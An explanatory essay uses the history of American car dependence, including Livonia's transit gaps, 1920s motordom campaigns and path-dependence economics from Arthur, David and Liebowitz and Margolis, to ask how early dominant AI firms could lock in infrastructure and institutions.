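# How early dominant AI firms could lock in infrastructure and institutions for decades: lessons from car dependence

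## What the comparison between cars and AI claims

A place is car-dependent when ordinary life there is impractical without a car. Car dependence is widespread in the United States, where homes, jobs and shops are often too far apart to walk between and many suburbs have few buses. It dates partly from the 1920s, when car makers, dealers and motor clubs helped write the rules for city streets. Zoning codes, parking requirements and motorways followed over the next half-century. Some writers see a parallel in artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies now build the strongest AI systems and own much of the computing infrastructure behind them, while governments, employers and utilities make long-term commitments based on their products. These writers worry that some of those commitments could be as hard to undo as the American suburb, and could bind people who had no part in making them.

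### A job in Livonia

Deanne Austin lives in Detroit and does not drive. For eight years, she took three buses each way to a manufacturing job in Livonia, a suburb two miles beyond the city's western boundary, and relied on relatives and ride-hailing when no bus was available. "I spent the majority of my day getting to work," she said in Michigan Public's *Wayne County voters to decide fate of countywide transit in primary millage* (2026).

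According to Model D's *Will metro Detroit suburbs buy into regional transit?*, 55 percent of Livonia's voters chose in 2005 to leave SMART, the regional bus system. When the buses stopped, a visually impaired student from Highland Park had to drop out of a university in Livonia, more than halfway to a degree.

The rest of the problem is Livonia's layout. Much of the city's workforce works in a strip of factories, office parks and big-box shops between Interstate 96 and Plymouth Road, where the roads have few or no sidewalks. According to the City of Livonia's *Mobility Needs Assessment* (2024), 92 percent of working residents travel by car. People who live outside the city hold over 90 percent of its 80,000 jobs, and more of them come from Detroit than from anywhere else. All five main roads that cross the strip have motorway ramps, and the strip also has five shopping centres and three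 public parking lots (Plymouth Road Development Authority, *Development Plan and Tax Increment Financing Plan*, 2025).

Hooyer (1964), in *The Transition from Township to City Government in Three Michigan Townships*, traced that pattern to 1948, when General Motors picked a site in what was then a semi-rural township for a large transmission plant. Another 25 plants followed, most of them in a mile-wide band along Plymouth Road and the Chesapeake and Ohio Railroad. Across the whole corridor running out from Detroit, factory employment rose from 1,500 in 1940 to 15,000 in 1955. The township became the city of Livonia in 1950, largely to keep its tax base, in Hooyer's judgement, and industry came to supply over 60 percent of the city's tax revenue. The population grew from about 17,000 to nearly 67,000 in ten years. The City of Livonia's *Livonia Starts Now* (2018) quotes planners who worked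 on the new city's roads, including Interstate 96, in the 1950s. They wrote that no other physical element of a community "is likely to be so permanent as its streets".

Industry moved out along the railway lines before the motorway came, and in Livonia the car companies were employers looking for land. Nobody set out to strand workers from Detroit. The case is good evidence of how long the effects of a decision about location can last, but not that car companies planned the result.

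The bus rule was much easier to change than the strip. Michigan's legislature abolished the right to opt out in 2024, and in August 2026 the county's voters approved a property tax to run buses everywhere. Livonia's voters rejected it by 77 votes, according to Mass Transit's *SMART plans for expansion into new communities after countywide vote passes* (2026). SMART has proposed a route along Plymouth Road as part of an expansion that runs to 2029. The development authority lists filling the gaps in the road's sidewalks as ongoing work until 2055.

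### Motordom and the dominant AI firms

In the 1920s car makers, dealers, motor clubs and related businesses called themselves motordom. Their position in cities was weak. The historian Peter Norton writes in Planetizen (2024) that pedestrians and streetcars filled the streets, judges held that the roadway belonged to everyone, and the industry had little confidence that most city people would ever drive. Pedestrians also far outnumbered drivers among voters. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that anger over traffic deaths would bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Hayes's remedy was to persuade city people that streets are for vehicles.

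The main dates in the American story, up to the interstate motorways, are these:

- 1922: Edward Mehren, a motordom insider, calls for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for".
- 1923: Campaigners in Cincinnati propose a device in every car to hold its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car makers gather enough support to defeat the proposal, as Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* relates.
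- 1925: Los Angeles puts into force a traffic ordinance that confines pedestrians downtown to crosswalks.
- 1927–28: Motordom insiders adapt the Los Angeles text into a model ordinance, which the US Department of Commerce issues. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California have adopted it in whole or in part.
- 1930: Most people now accept, "readily or grudgingly", that streets are chiefly for motor traffic, in Norton's words as quoted by the University of Virginia (2006).
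- 1939: General Motors shows visitors to the New York World's Fair a model of a future America built around motorways.
- 1956: Detroit's streetcar service ends in April after 93 years, according to the City of Royal Oak's *History of Transit in Southeast Michigan*. In June Congress passes the act that pays for the interstate motorways, with the federal government covering 90 percent of the cost.

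The dominant AI firms are the few companies that build the strongest AI models or supply most of the chips and cloud computing behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build leading models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent computing to others. These firms buy, sell and compete over compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Unlike the AI firms, motordom had a network of dealers and motor clubs in cities all over the country, some with close ties to the local council. But the AI firms are far fewer, and several are one another's customers and investors, so they may find it easier to act together.

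Other writers have compared technology companies with car makers. Paris Marx's book *Road to Nowhere* compares the car makers' takeover of North America with the power of today's technology industry, according to *Wrong Road*, a review in Real Life. The book is mostly about transport, and its examples are Uber, Tesla and Waymo. Because AI models don't take up street space as cars do, extending the comparison to AI in general takes more argument.

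### Four terms

A process is path dependent when its later choices depend on earlier ones, whether or not the result is bad. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, illustrates this with railway track. The British engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle because it was what he knew. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, yet over half the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because railways replace worn track to fit their existing wheels and worn wheels to fit their existing track, and they build new lines to match the ones they join.

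Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which an arrangement persists even when people know of a better one, because leaving it costs too much or requires too many people to agree. It is hard to measure because it depends on what people would do if they could, but a national poll comes close. In the Climate and Community Institute's *Cheated by Car Dependence* (2026), 73 percent of drivers said they had no choice but to drive as much as they do, while 53 percent wanted more options. The institute campaigns against car dependence, so these figures call for some caution. Even so, they suggest that many drivers who felt they had no choice did not say they wanted more options.

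A switching cost is the money, time and function a user loses by moving from one supplier or system to another. James Robertson, a Detroit factory worker, faced this cost when his Honda broke down and he could not afford another car on about ten dollars an hour. He walked 21 miles of his 46-mile round trip to a suburban job, as Streetsblog USA's *Man Walks 21 Miles to Commute Each Day* (2015) reported. Few people will accept a commute like that. By the institute's figures, the poorest households with cars spend 40 percent of their income on transport, while the poorest households without cars spend 7 percent. Some of the households without cars presumably live where buses run. But households that spend two-fifths of a small income to keep a car must expect to be worse off without one.

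A complementary investment is something that others build or learn because a technology exists. Offices bought typewriters with the QWERTY keyboard because trained typists knew it, and people learning to type chose QWERTY because offices had the machines. In Livonia, the complementary investments are the ramps, the parking lots and the shops that depend on both. People will make such investments if they expect the technology to stay, even if they have no loyalty to the company that first established it.

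### A firm, a technology and an arrangement

Lock-in can apply to a firm, a technology, or the laws and buildings designed around a technology, and arguments about it go wrong when people don't specify which they mean. A locked-in firm keeps its customers even though a rival offers something better. When a technology is locked in, every supplier sells it because users can't switch to a different kind. Laws and buildings are locked in when they stay designed around the technology no matter which firms supply it.

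Studebaker, an Indiana car maker, shows why the difference matters. One of its dealers commissioned the Los Angeles traffic ordinance, and the company endowed the first national institute of traffic engineering. Studebaker built its last car in 1966, but the street rules its dealer had promoted remained in state and city codes, and Americans kept driving. Studebaker owners could easily switch to a Chevrolet, but not to a streetcar line that had closed. On a smaller scale, the corridor in Livonia kept filling up after fire destroyed the General Motors transmission plant there in 1953.

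A technology can also change while the arrangement around it stays the same. An electric car has no petrol engine, but it still needs roads and parking, and its owner still has a long drive to work. Moore and Kay (2025) make this point in *From freedom to constraint*, though they also use "lock-in" for the $1.6 trillion that Americans owe on their cars. That debt is a different matter, because a car loan binds one household for a few years, while the distance between home and work remains after the loan is paid off.

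For AI, this means that the rise or fall of a particular company reveals less about lock-in than people on either side tend to suppose. If a leading developer went bankrupt next year and its customers moved to a competitor within a week, that would show that the firm had not locked them in. But the competitor might still depend on the same chips, and a state might have approved a power plant for data centres or written its purchasing rules around the kind of product both companies sell. Conversely, a company may hold most of a market for thirty years while nobody builds or legislates much around it. Its dominance is then a problem for competition policy and will probably end when the company gets into trouble.

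### The argument in four premises

The case for learning from cars rests on four premises, and evidence could count against any of them.

1. Early interests shaped the rules. This would be false if cities where the car lobby was weak adopted much the same rules at about the same time.
2. The results outlasted the conditions that produced them. This would be false if people free to start again today would choose much the same places, since their present wishes would then be explanation enough.
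3. Some present choices about AI share the features that made the car choices last: a long life, a great deal built around them, many parties who must agree to undo them, and a cost of leaving that grows with time. This would be false if governments and businesses turned out to reverse such choices cheaply and within a few years.
4. Alternatives were available at tolerable cost. This would be false if every option known at the time would have cost more than it saved.

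A person can reject the premise about early interests and still worry about lock-in. Stephenson's track width spread to railways around the world without his planning it. Rejecting the premise would, however, remove the grounds for blaming companies in particular, and some of the reason to watch AI firms more closely than anyone else who makes long-lived decisions.

Livonia rejected a tax for buses by 77 votes, which bears on whether car dependence has outlasted what people want. If nearly everyone in the city felt trapped by the car, the tax should have passed easily. Some of those who voted against it may like driving. Others may have opposed it because they already own cars and live in a place built for them, in which case car dependence itself partly produced the result. Path dependence makes such votes hard to interpret, because the places people grow up in also shape what they want.

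The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea of path dependence, would challenge the premise about alternatives more than any other. They argue that if undoing an outcome costs more than it gains, the outcome is the most efficient one available, however odd its history. Detroit did have the beginnings of an alternative. Its transit system carried 490 million riders a year at its peak in the 1940s, and a regional study in 1953 called for a balance of motorways and mass transit. But the study's recommendation was not a costed plan, and the peak fell partly in wartime, so it may overstate peacetime demand for streetcars. If the premise is false, Americans have little to regret about their choices, and the history of cars gives no reason to pay to keep options open in AI.

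The best evidence on cars is American, and much of the evidence on the street rules of the 1920s comes from one historian, Norton, whose research also underlies most popular accounts. Norton holds that Americans "never chose car dependency", but the record of who drafted which ordinance is not enough on its own to support that claim. Americans drive much more than any other people, as Norton notes, even though people in other rich countries could buy the same cars. Some cities abroad gave streets over to cars and later reclaimed them. These differences suggest that the car did not make a single outcome inevitable. The American case is therefore an extreme example of lock-in and a poor guide to how far it usually goes.

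## How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

The economist Brian Arthur's 1983 working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* opens with an imagined island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and has no preference for either side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because of a dog in the road or the position of the traffic lights, and the remaining drivers adopt it. After that, paying a few individuals to use the other side would not change the convention.

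The island is an example of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. The gain can come from compatibility with other users, as with railway gauges, or from experience, as when engineers improve an aircraft after watching it in service. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that such a market might go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but economists had no way to say which firm that would be. Arthur modelled adoption as a series of choices made in random order and calculated the odds of each outcome. He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

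### A race between two technologies

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one after another, and each must choose as soon as their old equipment wears out. They pick whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keep it for good. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. They arrive in a random order, which represents all the small events that an observer can't see.

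Puffert gives a version with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, an A-leaning person values A at 10 and B at 8, and a B-leaning person values them the other way round. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everybody. A natural preference is therefore worth 2, or as much as 20 earlier adopters. A B-leaning person compares these two sums:

- Value of A = 8 + 0.1 × (number who have adopted A)
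- Value of B = 10 + 0.1 × (number who have adopted B)

As long as A's lead is 20 or less, B-leaning people choose B. A's lead grows by one when an A-leaning person arrives and shrinks by one when a B-leaning person does, and the two are equally likely. Once the lead reaches 21, B-leaning people choose A too, so every later arrival adds to the lead and B never recovers. The reverse happens if B gets 21 ahead. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers, and either A or B is certain to reach a lead of 21 eventually.

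Because the coin is fair, A's chance of winning rises in a straight line from zero when it is 21 adopters behind to 100 percent when it is 21 ahead. A has a 50 percent chance from a level start and about a 74 percent chance (31 in 42) with a head start of 10. From a level start, the race lasts 441 adopters on average. If it lasts exactly that long, the winner finishes with 231 adopters and the loser with 210, so the market is still split almost evenly, 52 percent to 48, when the race ends.

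Much depends on preferences being evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* includes a formula for uneven preferences. Suppose 55 percent of people lean towards A. From a level start, A wins more than 98 percent of the time. Even with a head start of 10, B wins only about 11 percent of the time, and it needs a lead of 18 to become the favourite. Chance events and early manoeuvres decide the outcome when preferences are closely balanced. If most Americans would have preferred driving anyway, the events of the 1920s may have mattered much less than they seem to.

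Lock-in also requires returns that keep rising as adoption grows. If returns diminish, as when a country runs out of good sites for dams, the technology that has fallen behind becomes the better choice and the market settles at an even split. Arthur notes that if the gains from further adoption run out at some point, two technologies may share a market indefinitely.

### What it costs to turn back

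Suppose a government wants to make B competitive again after A has won. It has to pay each new adopter enough to make up the difference in value. The table uses the same numbers as before. The last column shows the average total cost of reducing A's lead to 20 if the government pays each new adopter the minimum needed to get them to choose B.

| A's lead | Payment to a B-leaning adopter | Payment to an A-leaning adopter | Total bill to cut the lead to 20 |
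|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 5 | about 26 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | 484 |
| 200 | 18 | 22 | 1,989 |

Doubling the lead from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the cost to the government. Even then, the government gains very little, because B has a 1 in 42 chance of winning when it is 20 behind.

Arthur applied this reasoning to road and rail freight, which both get cheaper per ton as they carry more. A well-timed lobbying effort or a new industrial district could tip traffic towards one of them. A small subsidy to the loser would then have no lasting effect, and one large enough to work might drive out the winner. Intervening costs least near the start, but that is also when a government knows least about which technology is better. Arthur acknowledged that trying out many unproven technologies has obvious drawbacks.

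### When somebody owns the technology

Arthur left out patents and trade secrets, and assumed that any firm could use the technologies he studied and that nobody set their price. These assumptions fit the petrol car reasonably well, since many rival firms made it, but they fit AI less well because the dominant AI firms set the prices of their own models and chips.

Economists call a technology with an owner "sponsored", a term that comes largely from Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's work in the 1980s. Another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes, shows what a sponsor can do. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. If neither has an owner, the first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Yet over a hundred adopters, B would have been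 worth 1,885 in total, compared with 1,495 for A.

The critics Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this is a business opportunity. A firm that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later, which economists call penetration pricing. On Arthur's numbers, the firm would need to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to match what A offers, but could then charge later adopters up to 948 as B improved. The better technology would win, and its owner would gain up to 885 overall.

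At those prices, the adopters are worse off with B than they would have been with A, even though B is the better technology. Each ends up with a value of 10, the same as from being the first to adopt A, for a total of 1,000. The unowned A would have given them 1,495. This is the extreme case, since it assumes that the owner can charge each customer the most they would pay and that no rival sells anything like B.

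Switching costs produce a similar pattern even without increasing returns. In their survey of the research, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe this pattern as bargains followed by rip-offs. A supplier can raise an existing customer's price by almost as much as switching would cost them. When suppliers compete hard for new customers, they may give back much of this later profit through early discounts, though not always to the people who pay the higher prices. A low price for an AI service today is therefore weak evidence of what an office will pay once it has retrained its staff around the service. The price may be low because computing has become cheaper, or because the supplier expects to recover the money later.

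Ownership also fails to help when a technology harms people who don't buy it. A sponsor can outbid its rivals if its technology is worth more to its customers, but the bids don't reflect the effects on everyone else, such as pedestrians in a city of cars.

### David's three conditions

The economic historian Paul David came to the subject through old machinery. In articles in the 1980s he named three conditions that together make a path hard to leave, as Puffert summarises them:

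- Technical interrelatedness: the parts of a system have to fit one another.
- Scale economies: a common technique is cheaper or better when more people use it.
- Quasi-irreversible investment: people have put money or training into the technique that they can't get back.

Interrelated parts and scale economies make gradual change impractical, and sunk investment makes changing everything at once expensive.

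Britain's coal wagons met all three conditions. They were small, often decrepit, and built to suit the tracks and terminals of an early railway. The railways would gain little until most of the fleet had been replaced. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and regulations obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The historian Peter Scott calculated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from this. The small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War.

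### Harmless, unlucky or avoidable

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, agree that old choices leave lasting traces. They deny that markets often get stuck in mistakes, and they divide path dependence into three degrees:

1. First degree: the early choice persists and does no harm. Someone who happened to part their hair on the left goes on doing so.
2. Second degree: the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
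3. Third degree: people knew, or could have known, of a better arrangement that was worth its cost, and failed to adopt it.

In their view, only the third counts as a market failure. To show one, a critic has to name a workable remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of organising it. They expect few such cases, because anyone who spots one can profit by fixing it.

David's best-known case was the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout reduced jamming in an early typewriter that soon went out of use, and typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak in the 1930s, recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) report in *Path Dependence* that the main evidence for this was a US Navy study supervised by Dvorak himself, then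 a lieutenant commander. In the ergonomic studies they prefer, the Dvorak layout's advantage is 2 to 6 percent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates it at about 10 percent.

On those figures, retraining would not be worth the cost, so QWERTY is poor evidence that markets keep bad products. But according to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's point about the typing schools. That point remains a plausible explanation of how the keyboard won.

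The videocassette is a better case for the critics. In April 1975 Sony released Betamax, which recorded for one hour. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine in the United States that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was ahead. By 1983 Betamax had 12 percent of world sales. In four tests, *Consumer Reports* judged the VHS picture better twice and the Betamax picture better once, with one tie. The story that the better format lost is still popular, though, and IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, has repeated it. Sony's two-year lead mattered less than the longer recording time that people wanted, presumably because most eventual buyers had yet to choose. Increasing returns mattered later, as shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which helps explain why Sony finally gave up on Betamax.

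In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) argued that his critics had defined the problem away. If everyone would gain from leaving an arrangement even after paying every cost of leaving, they would have left already, so third-degree cases are bound to be "as scarce as hens' teeth". A year earlier, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, he had called their reasoning circular because it ruled out market failure by assuming that markets would correct it. He argued that once increasing returns have been shown, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best option won, and those who think it did should prove it. He has a point about the theory, but it shows only that a market could have gone wrong, and the critics had better evidence on whether the markets for keyboards and videocassettes did.

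Two of David's other replies are more useful for thinking about cars. One is that a government may be able to fix a problem that no entrepreneur could profit from fixing. The other is that the harm may be the cost of escaping an earlier choice. In the 1990s, companies and governments faced a bill of about $300 billion, by the figure David used, to repair software that could not handle the year 2000. By then the repair was worth paying for, so an economist could count it as a sound investment, even though writing the programs differently in the first place might have cost almost nothing.

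### Which degree fits car dependence

If car dependence is harmless, its history offers no warning about AI. If it is harmful but nobody could have foreseen the harm, the warning is too vague to show which AI commitments a government should avoid, although it may still justify spending something on option value, the extra worth of a choice that can be changed later. The warning is strong only if people at the time could have foreseen the harm and had a worthwhile alternative.

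Cincinnati's speed-limit campaigners saw trouble coming, and Detroit's 1953 regional study warned of it too, so ignorance is not the whole explanation. We lack good evidence that the alternatives would have been worth their cost, and such evidence is hard to get. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same difficulty about electric cars. Some people say electric cars would have beaten petrol cars if firms had worked on batteries since 1900, but nobody can know how good those batteries would have become. It is equally impossible to know how Detroit would have turned out with a metro. Comparisons with cities abroad that had the same cars but different rules can narrow the range of guesses, though they can't settle the matter.

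Arthur suggests that petrol engines gained their decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898 because one or two designs were better for a while, and that steam might have done as well with equal development. This argument is separate from the one about car dependence, because steam cars would have needed just as much parking.

Liebowitz and Margolis hold that opportunities already lost are of no interest for government policy. That is sensible advice for someone deciding what to do about Plymouth Road today, but governments and companies are still making many of their commitments on AI. Their position is more usefully compared with that of cities choosing what to build in the 1920s and 1950s, whether or not rebuilding those cities now would be worth the cost.

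### Laws have no owner

The argument that markets correct their own mistakes relies on someone being able to buy the better option cheaply and sell it at a profit, which nobody can do with a zoning code. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that they are "less sanguine" that law will avoid getting stuck where it develops out of earlier law. But they also cite Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of American state laws on limited liability companies, which found no strong tendency for the first version of a provision to become the standard one. Motordom's model traffic ordinance came closer to becoming a standard in the late 1920s, possibly because an organised industry and a federal department backed it.

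*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) gives three reasons why rules last. People follow a rule partly because they expect others to. Organisations invest in procedures and private languages that their members take time to learn. And each new rule has to fit the existing ones, so changing an old rule disturbs those added since. David also notes that people who stand to gain from a technical or legal standard have a reason to subsidise its early adoption. For a law, that could mean paying for the drafting or for the first test case.

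Politicians may also deliberately make a bargain hard to change so that nobody can back out of it, a suggestion Liebowitz and Margolis credit to the economist Oliver Williamson. Once in force, a law also creates beneficiaries who will defend it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback.

Technology and law often make each other hard to change. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) argues that industrial economies became tied to fossil fuels this way, as energy systems and institutions developed together. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) conclude from a mathematical model that breaking out of lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology itself. Nationalisation was that force for the coal wagons. David suggests that microwave transmission played the same role in the American telephone system, where from the 1950s it undermined the rules protecting AT&T's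 position and eventually led to the company's break-up.

Liebowitz and Margolis therefore give good reason to doubt that a poor AI product will hold its market for decades just because it came first. Their argument is much less reassuring about electricity regulation, procurement law or building codes written with today's AI firms in mind.

### Four questions for any commitment

The theory suggests four questions to ask about a commitment, whether it is a street rule or a data centre.

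1. How long does it last? Durable equipment and skills are the plainest reason for an old choice to persist. On its own this is a minor problem, since it ends when the equipment wears out.
2. What do others build around it? Complementary investments, and parts that have to fit one another, can keep an arrangement going long after the original equipment has gone to scrap.
3. Who must agree to undo it? A household can replace a video recorder by itself, while a railway can't usefully change its gauge unless its neighbours do.
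4. How fast does the cost of leaving grow? In Arthur's model it climbs steeply as the lead widens. It can also level off, or fall when something new comes along, as it did for telephones.

These four questions measure how hard a commitment is to reverse, not whether it is bad. The rule about which side of the road to drive on would be as hard to reverse as anything by all four measures, but hardly anyone wants to get rid of it.

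Here is how three of the cases above compare.

| | Betamax in 1977 | British coal wagons | Spain's broad railway gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | The life of a recorder | Decades | Indefinitely, as track and wheels wear out at different times |
| What others build around it | Home recordings and, later, film rental | Terminals, sidings and shunting equipment | Trains and connecting lines |
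| Who must agree to undo it | Each household | Collieries, railways and the state | The national rail network |
| How fast the cost of leaving grows | Slowly until film rental spread | With each wagon and siding added | With each mile of line |
| What happened | VHS overtook it within months | Replaced after nationalisation | Mostly still there, with conversion estimated at $5 billion |

Betamax differs from the other two cases on every row, so the three cases can't show which question matters most. The coal wagons suggest that who must agree deserves particular attention. They were worth replacing, according to Scott's figures, and they went out of use soon after a single owner could decide.

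## How far car companies caused car dependence

In 1910 most Americans would have agreed that city streets were open to everyone and were no place for fast driving, but by 1930 most would not. The first of the four premises is that the car industry caused part of this change, and there is good evidence for this in the case of traffic law. The evidence is much weaker for the more famous claim that General Motors destroyed the streetcars. Another possible explanation for both the new traffic laws and the loss of the streetcars, and a simpler one, is that people wanted cars.

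### The street as common ground

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that custom let people use the street as they liked, as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played there and vendors sold from pushcarts. The courts mostly agreed with this custom. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists", and an Illinois court later struck down a city rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert said in 1923 that juries tended to make the car owner pay, regardless of who was at fault.

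Speed limits were a bigger commercial threat. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was ten miles an hour, and by 1919 Indiana had only raised its limit from eight to ten. Police could hardly enforce such limits, but a car that obeyed them had little advantage over a horse.

Norton estimates that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. According to figures he gave the University of Virginia, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 18.

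### Cincinnati votes on speed

In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for an ordinance requiring cars to have governors, devices that would hold them to 25 miles an hour. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour. Cincinnati's car businesses paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and the ordinance lost by seven to one, according to a local headline that Norton cites.

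Norton argues that the scare taught motordom to fight for a different idea of what streets were for. He also writes in Planetizen that motordom could not turn to democratic processes for relief. That is hard to reconcile with Cincinnati, where motordom had just won a popular vote by a landslide.

Many of the 42,000 petitioners can't have voted for their own proposal. If they all had, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 336,000 votes in total, in a city of at most 420,000 people, including children. Perhaps the advertising changed their minds, or perhaps people sign petitions for things they don't much want. The campaign may well have decided the vote, but the margin also suggests that support for slow cars was shallow.

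### Teaching people to blame the pedestrian

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" first meant someone who didn't know how to walk in a city, including people who got in the way of others on the pavement. By 1909 drivers had taken up the word to answer "joy rider", the pedestrian's insult for them. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to people who crossed in mid-block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

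Motor clubs and safety campaigners turned to ridicule because rules had failed. Cities had painted crosswalks since about 1915, but most pedestrians ignored them. In Kansas City, women hit policemen with their parasols when told to keep out of the roadway. Campaigners in San Francisco brought pedestrians before mock outdoor courts in 1920. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards explaining that cutting across corners had been fine in the days of horses. At a parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown while the crowd laughed.

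Car manufacturers tried to influence how newspapers covered accidents. Early in 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, set up an accident news service. Reporters filled in the chamber's forms, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent statistics back for the papers to print. George Graham, who proposed the service, announced before any forms arrived that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

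That November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, said it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used the word from all years up to 1922, against 124 uses in 1924 alone. The timing fits both the industry's campaign and the city safety weeks, which also spread the term with help from police and reformers. Cobb suspected the industry's influence but admitted he wasn't sure.

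Even groups with money and organisation could not make every word catch on. The American Automobile Association (AAA) held a competition for an insult to reckless drivers and chose "flivverboob", but did little to promote it, and the word faded. So did "jay driver", which pedestrians' defenders preferred. In Norton's view, "jay driver" lacked a powerful sponsor, but it also fitted poorly because people found it hard to think of someone in a fast machine as a bumpkin.

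### A dealer, a doctoral student and a model law

The campaign's aims became law in Los Angeles. Paul Hoffman, Studebaker's leading salesman in the region, headed the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private coalition that included the electric railways but was dominated by car interests. A traffic code written by a car salesman would have looked self-interested, so in July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a former English teacher who was writing a Harvard doctorate on city traffic. In 1956 Hoffman said of his involvement, "I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest," as Planetizen quotes him.

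McClintock's draft reserved the roadway mainly for vehicles and streetcars, except at crosswalks and safety zones. Downtown, pedestrians had to obey signals, and where there were none they had to raise a hand to stop traffic. McClintock told the press that the old common-law rule of equal rights in the roadway had to give way to modern transport.

The ordinance took effect in January 1925, but the Automobile Club of Southern California had persuaded the city to delay enforcing it. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast talks on the new rules each night. Police then blew whistles at offenders and sent them back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. They made few arrests at first, which also kept cases away from judges who might have upheld the old law. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the club, conceded that pedestrian control was not hard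 to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

California's motor clubs worked with McClintock to turn the ordinance into a uniform code for the state's cities. A committee chaired by a Cadillac salesman produced the national model that the Commerce Department issued. New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin enacted versions of it.

The campaign had three steps:

1. Redefine the problem. People had asked how to protect everyone in the street from fast cars. Motordom got them to ask how to keep pedestrians out of the cars' way.
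2. Supply the expert. McClintock had real knowledge of traffic, and his Harvard research gave the ordinance an authority that Hoffman lacked. Studebaker later made him director of the traffic institute it endowed.
3. Supply the template. A council with no traffic specialist of its own could adopt a finished code far more cheaply than it could write one.

This could all be done openly, and much of it without help from carmakers in Detroit. The main actors in Los Angeles were a car dealer and a motor club. They may have sincerely believed that their rules would save lives, and the rules may have done so in a city already full of fast cars.

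A proper test of the premise would compare the dates and wording of ordinances in cities with strong and weak car lobbies, which Norton's history does not do. It does show that some officials wanted to control pedestrians before the industry had organised. New York's police commissioner tried in 1915, and Washington had announced a ban on jaywalking by 1917. These early efforts mostly had little effect. Most likely, police would have kept asking for crossing rules as traffic grew, and the industry supplied the wording and a way to get people to comply.

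Even then, most pedestrians kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe, Norton writes. They also gave way to cars even when they had the right of way. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that hardly anyone used the right to stop traffic with a raised hand, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Some of the change in the streets came from fear of being run over, and would have happened without any ordinance.

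### What the court found about National City Lines

A better-known story, that General Motors bought up the streetcars and scrapped them, is based on a real prosecution. In 1947 a federal grand jury indicted General Motors, Firestone, Mack, Standard Oil of California and Phillips Petroleum, along with National City Lines, a holding company that owned local transit systems. An appeals court upheld the convictions four years later, and its opinion, *United States v. National City Lines, Inc., et al* (Lindley, 1951), describes the arrangement in detail.

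National had begun in 1920 with two second-hand buses in Minnesota. In 1938 it made a plan to buy transit systems in cities where, in the court's words, "street cars were no longer practicable", and to run buses instead. It had little capital, so it asked its suppliers for money. They paid over $9 million for preferred stock in National and its affiliate Pacific City Lines, at prices above the market. In return they got ten-year contracts to supply all the buses, tyres and fuel that the local companies needed. The contracts also barred new equipment that ran on anything but gas, which ruled out electric vehicles. By 1947 the group had 46 systems in 45 cities.

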